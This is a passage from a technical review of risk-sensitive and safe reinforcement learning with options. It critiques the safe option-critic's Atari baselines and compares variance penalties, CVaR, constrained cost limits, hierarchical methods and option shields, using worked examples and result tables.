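| Amidar | 283.9 | 133.4 | 169.1 | 172.7 | 925.43 |
| Q\*bert | 21307.5 | 4589.8 | 11020.8 | 14175.8 | 17642.0 |

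DQN (deep Q-network) is an earlier method that learns the value of each action with a neural network, and the next two agents are refinements of it. All the borrowed numbers come from a table by Mnih and colleagues, who label them "human starts" results. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced this test in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar situations. The agent takes over at one of 100 points in games that a human professional was playing. Only the points the agent earns itself count, and the game stops after 30 minutes, including the time the human has already played.

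Jain and colleagues report an average over 100 games for their own agents and don't mention such a handover. If their agents played from the normal start, the comparison gave them a large advantage, because they had a full board, a familiar opening and credit for every point.

The details can matter a lot. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) lists DQN at 3,432 in Ms. Pac-Man and 1,269 in Amidar. Both scores are higher than Safe-A2OC's, although these are the two games where Safe-A2OC had supposedly beaten agents without options. This comparison isn't exact either, because these DQN agents trained for 200 million frames and played with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose.

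The A3C column also lists only the highest score for each game from the three versions that Mnih and colleagues tested, which favours A3C. The Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert scores come from a version with a memory that trained for four days, and the Amidar score comes from a version without a memory that trained for one day.

In the published scores for Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar, A2OC beat every borrowed baseline even without the penalty (ψ = 0), so the penalty doesn't explain its lead. A fair test of options would have required training A3C for the same 80 million frames and testing it in the same way. Comparing different values of ψ avoids mismatched tests, so it gives better evidence about the penalty.

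### Atari scores since then

All of these scores are now far behind the best agents. Clark and colleagues give the following results after 200 million frames with sticky actions, alongside reference scores for random play and a professional human player:

| | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 307 | 6 | 164 |
| Human professional | 6,952 | 1,720 | 13,455 |
| BTR + RISE | 12,923 | 14,387 | 120,112 |
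| Dreamer-v3 | 24,079 | 3,612 | 201,084 |
| MEME | 25,159 | 7,280 | 137,998 |

The best score in each game is 9 to 16 times Safe-A2OC's best, although these agents trained for two and a half times as long. Safe-A2OC beat the human reference score only in Q\*bert. BTR + RISE is Clark and colleagues' own agent. It extends an earlier agent with a form of memory that needs little computation, and it can train on a high-end desktop computer in less than a day.

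Options have also become more competitive on Atari. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) write that earlier methods for discovering options worked only in fairly simple settings, relied on hand-built features or gave little improvement over learning without options. Their agent, Wayfarer, finds features of the game that change slowly as it plays and trains options to increase or decrease them. This lets it learn useful options even when rewards are rare. Each option ends with a fixed probability at each step, rather than the agent learning when to stop it.

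Wayfarer achieved the best results of any agent that learns from a single stream of experience on ten especially difficult Atari games. The largest gains came in games that need long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Wayfarer chooses options and actions by average return alone. But its network estimates the whole distribution of returns, so a designer could make it more cautious by giving more weight to bad outcomes.

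## Later versions and other ways to make options safe

The safe option-critic penalises only the first squared TD error of an episode. In later work, Jain and Precup penalised the variance of the whole return instead, which includes the effect of randomness at any point in the episode.

### Penalising the whole return

The formula comes from Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, who wanted to estimate how much the return of a fixed policy varies. They stated it for states. Jain later rewrote it for an action a in state s, followed by state s′ and action a′:

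σ(s, a) = E[δ² + γ²σ(s′, a′)], where δ = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here σ is the variance of the return from that point on. The first term covers the randomness of the current step, and the second covers that of all later steps. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a random amount by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

Suppose a robot takes five ordinary steps and then a frozen one, whose reward has a variance of 225. Moves are deterministic, γ = 0.99 and ψ = 0.1. The first step's outcome is predictable, so the original penalty is 0. Under the new formula, σ is 225 at the frozen step, about 220.5 one step earlier and about 203.5 at the start, which makes the penalty about 20.3. In the earlier example, the short route was worth 45.7 and the detour 41.3. If the ice is on the sixth step of the short route, that route still scores higher under the original objective. The new objective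 reduces its score to about 25, so the robot should take the detour.

The new δ also uses the state where the agent lands, so a slide on the ice counts as risk even if it earns no immediate reward. But the agent's own random choice of next action counts as risk too, so an agent that is still exploring can get a penalty even in an environment with no randomness.

An agent can learn σ directly, the way it learns values, by treating δ² as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. Older methods estimated the average squared return and subtracted the square of the average return. When Sherstan and colleagues tried both methods on a chain of four states, the older estimate fell well below zero if the agent learned the values faster than the squared returns, although a variance can't be negative. The direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct value.

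### Risk in every part of the option-critic

*Safe Policy Learning with Constrained Return Variance* (Jain, 2019) built this variance into the option-critic. The intra-option policies favour actions with a high Q − ψσ at every step. The policy over options learns to choose options by the same score, and an option becomes more likely to stop where its score falls below the average for that state.

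This closes two gaps in the original method. First, in the earlier junction example, the original agent preferred an erratic option worth 45 to a steady one worth 44. If the erratic option's return has a variance of 225, a ψ of 0.1 cuts its score to 22.5, and the new version picks the steady option. Second, an option heading for the ice can learn to stop and let a safer one take over. Jain also allowed ψ to differ between state-option pairs, but kept it constant in the experiments.

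The evidence for this version is thin. Jain tested the options only in the four rooms, using a table of values, four options, and rewards in the frozen hallway with a standard deviation of 8. Over 100 runs, the safe agent's returns had a smaller standard deviation, and in 100 test episodes it went through the frozen hallway less often. Jain also tested agents on two simulated robots, Half Cheetah and Humanoid, but those agents had no options. Jain left tests of the options with neural networks to future work. The method sets no limit on the variance, despite the word "constrained" in the title.

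### The same penalty without options

The most thorough test of the whole-return penalty dropped options altogether. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, maximised the average of Q − ψσ over an ordinary policy π. Their gradient adds up contributions from every step k of an episode:

∇J = E[Σₖ (γᵏ Σₐ ∇π(a | sₖ) · Q(sₖ, a) − ψγ²ᵏ Σₐ ∇π(a | sₖ) · σ(sₖ, a))]

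The agent shifts probability towards actions with high value and low variance. The variance part fades faster with time because its discount is squared. With γ = 0.99, a state reached after 50 steps has a weight of about 0.61 in the value part and 0.37 in the variance part.

The derivation repeats a mistake from the safe option-critic by dropping the effect of the policy on δ. This is justified in general only if neither the next state nor the next action is random. Suppose a step leads to room A or room B with equal odds. Room B gives no reward, and in room A the agent chooses between guaranteed rewards of 40 and 0. Ignoring discounting, the whole return has a variance of 400 if the agent always takes the 40, and no variance if it always takes the 0. However, both actions in room A have σ = 0, so the published gradient never discourages taking the 40. That behaviour is sensible, but it doesn't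 follow the stated objective.

Jain and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if it updates the values fastest, the variances more slowly and the policy slowest. The proof covers only finite environments where the values are stored in a table, and agents that learn from their own current behaviour. Because the gradient is missing a term, the policy the algorithm converges to need not be a local optimum of the objective.

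The experiments measure variance better than the original ones, whose learning curves mixed the variability of each agent with differences between agents. At successive points in training, Jain and colleagues ran each agent's current policy for 800 episodes to measure the variance of that policy's return. In the four rooms, over 100 training runs, the penalised agent had a similar average return to an ordinary actor-critic and a much lower variance. Very high values of ψ again curbed exploration and hurt performance.

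They also tested the penalty on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, by adding it to a widely used method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The last column below, calculated from their averages, gives the fall in variance that would result if the penalised agent's score simply fell by the same proportion in every episode.

| Robot | Mean return, PPO → penalised | Change in mean | Fall in variance | Fall from lower scores alone |
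|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1557 → 1373 | −12% | 93% | 22% |
| Hopper | 1944 → 1624 | −16% | 39.4% | 30% |
| Walker2d | 3058 → 2625 | −14% | 23.9% | 26% |

In HalfCheetah, the agent's scores became far more consistent, with a modest loss in mean performance. In Walker2d, they were no steadier relative to their average than before. Jain and colleagues say that mean performance suffers "slightly", which understates losses of 12% to 16%.

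### Where variance misjudges safety

Extending the penalty to the whole return leaves a more basic problem, because unexpectedly high returns increase variance just as low ones do. Suppose a state gives a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability. Its mean is 50 and its variance is 2,500, so with ψ = 0.1 it scores 50 − 250 = −200. The agent would therefore choose a certain 0 over a gamble that can never return less than 0, and it would do the same for any ψ above 0.02.

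Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give a similar example with two robot controllers and four equally likely disturbances. Across the four disturbances, the first controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second never has a lower cost than the first, but it is rated less risky if risk is measured by the mean plus the variance, which is 3.4375 for the second and 3.75 for the first. This measure therefore lacks what they call monotonicity, which requires that a choice not be ranked as riskier than another if it is at least as good whatever happens. Mean plus variance has only one of the six properties they think a robot's measure of risk should have.

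The flaw is hard to fix. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a minimal correction that restores monotonicity, but even without noise, the optimal routes it produced still included pointless steps at some levels of risk aversion. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses penalising the variance of single-step rewards instead, which tends to give smoother behaviour. But this would penalise a robot that reliably earns nothing for nine steps and 50 on the tenth.

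Other measures of spread work better than variance. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, compared nine measures and found that the variance-based ones made learning unstable. The Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between two independent outcomes, was one of the two most consistent. For the 0-or-100 gamble it is 25, so a weight of 0.1 takes off 2.5 points, compared with 250 for variance.

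A measure of spread can't detect harm that doesn't affect the reward. If a robot knocks over a vase every time it takes the short route, and this doesn't change the reward, the return is as high and as predictable as it would be without the vase. The robot therefore gets no penalty for knocking it over, whatever the value of ψ.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. For the 0-or-100 gamble, this average is 0, so the gamble ranks equal to a certain 0 and well below a certain 50. An agent using CVaR can therefore be cautious without preferring an option that is never better than the alternative. CVaR has all six of Majumdar and Pavone's properties. In 2014, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, adopted it for measuring market risk.

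CVaR can be inconsistent when decisions come in sequence. Majumdar and Pavone show that a plan can fail a CVaR limit at the start even though it would pass from every state the robot could reach on the next step. They suggest applying the measure one step at a time, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, brought conditional value at risk to the option-critic. Their agent minimises its average loss while keeping the average of the worst 10% of losses below a limit. The losses vary partly because the simulator's settings, including the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, vary. This deals with a danger that the safe option-critic ignores, such as a corridor that was predictable in training but has since iced over, provided that the designer included icy floors in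 the simulation.

Hiraoka and colleagues tested their method on three simulated robots, with 36 training runs for each result. Their options did better in the worst cases than options trained only for the average, and better on average than options trained only for the worst case. One robot learned one option for running and a second for steadying itself, which it used mainly under rare settings. The method depends on the designer's probabilities for those settings and doesn't correct them from real-world experience.

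### Limits on a separate cost

A more direct way to deal with the vase is to give the agent a second signal. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a limit. The designer might set a cost of 1 for each broken vase. Many methods penalise the cost and raise the penalty weight while the agent is over the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance.

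Jain and Precup also moved in this direction with *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Jain, Vaswani and colleagues, 2022), which develops a method that needs little tuning and proves a bound on its average constraint violation. With a table of exact values, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds of learning, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Some error remains when the values are approximate. The safe option-critic lacks this kind of guarantee, but the 2022 method doesn't use options.

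Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, point out that a limit on expected total danger can still allow a car to crash, because it spreads the danger of one moment over the whole journey. They train a separate emergency controller to keep the system within a set of safe states.

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) combined a cost limit with a hierarchy in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ITES, uses subgoals instead of options. A high-level policy regularly picks a nearby place to reach, and a low-level policy works out the movements. One learned model predicts which places are safe. Another predicts the results of actions, so during training the low-level policy can learn from imagined steps as well as real ones.

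They tested a four-legged robot in two mazes, where each step too close to a wall cost 1, and a robot arm pushing an object around a hazardous area. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 0.88 | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 25 |
| W-shaped maze | 0.35 | 183 ± 16.5 | 200 |
| Robot arm | 0.42 | 12.8 ± 0.87 | 25 |

Most of the methods without a hierarchy almost never succeeded, and several stayed under the cost limit in the C-shaped maze by standing still, so low cost alone is poor evidence that an agent is useful. The hierarchy seems to account for most of the success in that maze, because a version with no safety components succeeded about as often. Adding the safety components to that version cut its cost violations by 42%.

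Gorbov and colleagues say that their method consistently met the limit across training runs, but their results in the C-shaped maze cast doubt on that. Costs can't be negative, so if 17.3 is a standard deviation, some results must have been above 25. The limits are also loose, since the robot may spend 200 of its 500 steps in the danger zone in the W-shaped maze.

### Shields

A shield checks the agent's choices as it makes them and blocks or discourages those that break safety rules. Early shields gave firm guarantees, but only if the rules and the model of the environment were accurate. Later "probabilistic logic" shields didn't need the model. They estimated the chance that each action was safe, but usually only one step ahead, so they could miss danger that came later. For example, a driver who accelerates towards a green light may be safe for now but unable to stop when it turns red.

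Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extended these shields to whole options. They estimate the chance that an option w will run safely from state s until it stops:

P(safe | s, w) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (β_w(s′) + (1 − β_w(s′)) · P(safe | s′, w))]

An option finishes safely if its current action is safe and it then either stops or continues safely from s′. An option that takes three steps, each with a 90% chance of being safe, has a 73% chance of finishing safely. The agent learns these chances with TD updates, much as it learns values.

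The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its chance of being safe, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, an agent that would choose a 10%-safe option 80% of the time and a 90%-safe option 20% of the time instead chooses them about 31% and 69% of the time. The shield changes nothing if every option is equally dangerous, and it blocks an option completely only if the option's estimated chance of being safe is zero.

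Ascari and colleagues tested this in a simulated city, training each method ten times. On the larger map, the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians on the shortest route. They counted violations throughout training, which the safe option-critic's experiments did not do. An agent that learned its shield during training had 87% fewer violations than an agent with the same options and no safety mechanism, and 83% fewer than one that was penalized for violations. An agent with a shield trained beforehand had close to zero violations. All of these agents learned to reach the goal.

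In tuning runs, the harshest setting for the agent penalised for violations cut them from 773 to 206, but the agent then never reached the goal, which is a common problem. The comparison also favours the shield, which started with correct rules and noise-free sensors, while the penalised agent had to learn from its violations.

On a smaller map, the agent sometimes had to repeat its previous move, as if it couldn't brake in time. There, the option shield learned during training led to 75% fewer violations than a one-step shield. This supports judging the safety of a whole option, as Jain, Khetarpal and Precup also wanted to do. However, Ascari and colleagues supplied the options in advance, each taking the agent to the next junction in a given direction. If the agent were learning its options at the same time, their chances of being safe would keep changing, and the shield would have to adjust.

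### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what the designer has to know beforehand:

| Method | What the designer supplies besides the reward | What the method controls |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option-critic | A penalty weight and the number of options | Unpredictability, with no limit |
| CVaR options (Hiraoka and colleagues) | Likely simulator settings and a loss limit | The average of the worst 10% of losses |
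| ITES (Gorbov and colleagues) | A cost signal, a cost limit and a way to turn states into goals | Average cost per episode |
| Option shield (Ascari and colleagues) | Safety rules, sensors and ready-made options | The chance of choosing an unsafe option |

The safe option-critic requires the least from the designer, so it is the easiest method to apply when nobody can list the hazards in advance. But it can detect a hazard only through erratic rewards or values, and no setting of ψ corresponds to a known number of accidents. A designer who can already define an accident can use that knowledge directly in a cost function or a rule.
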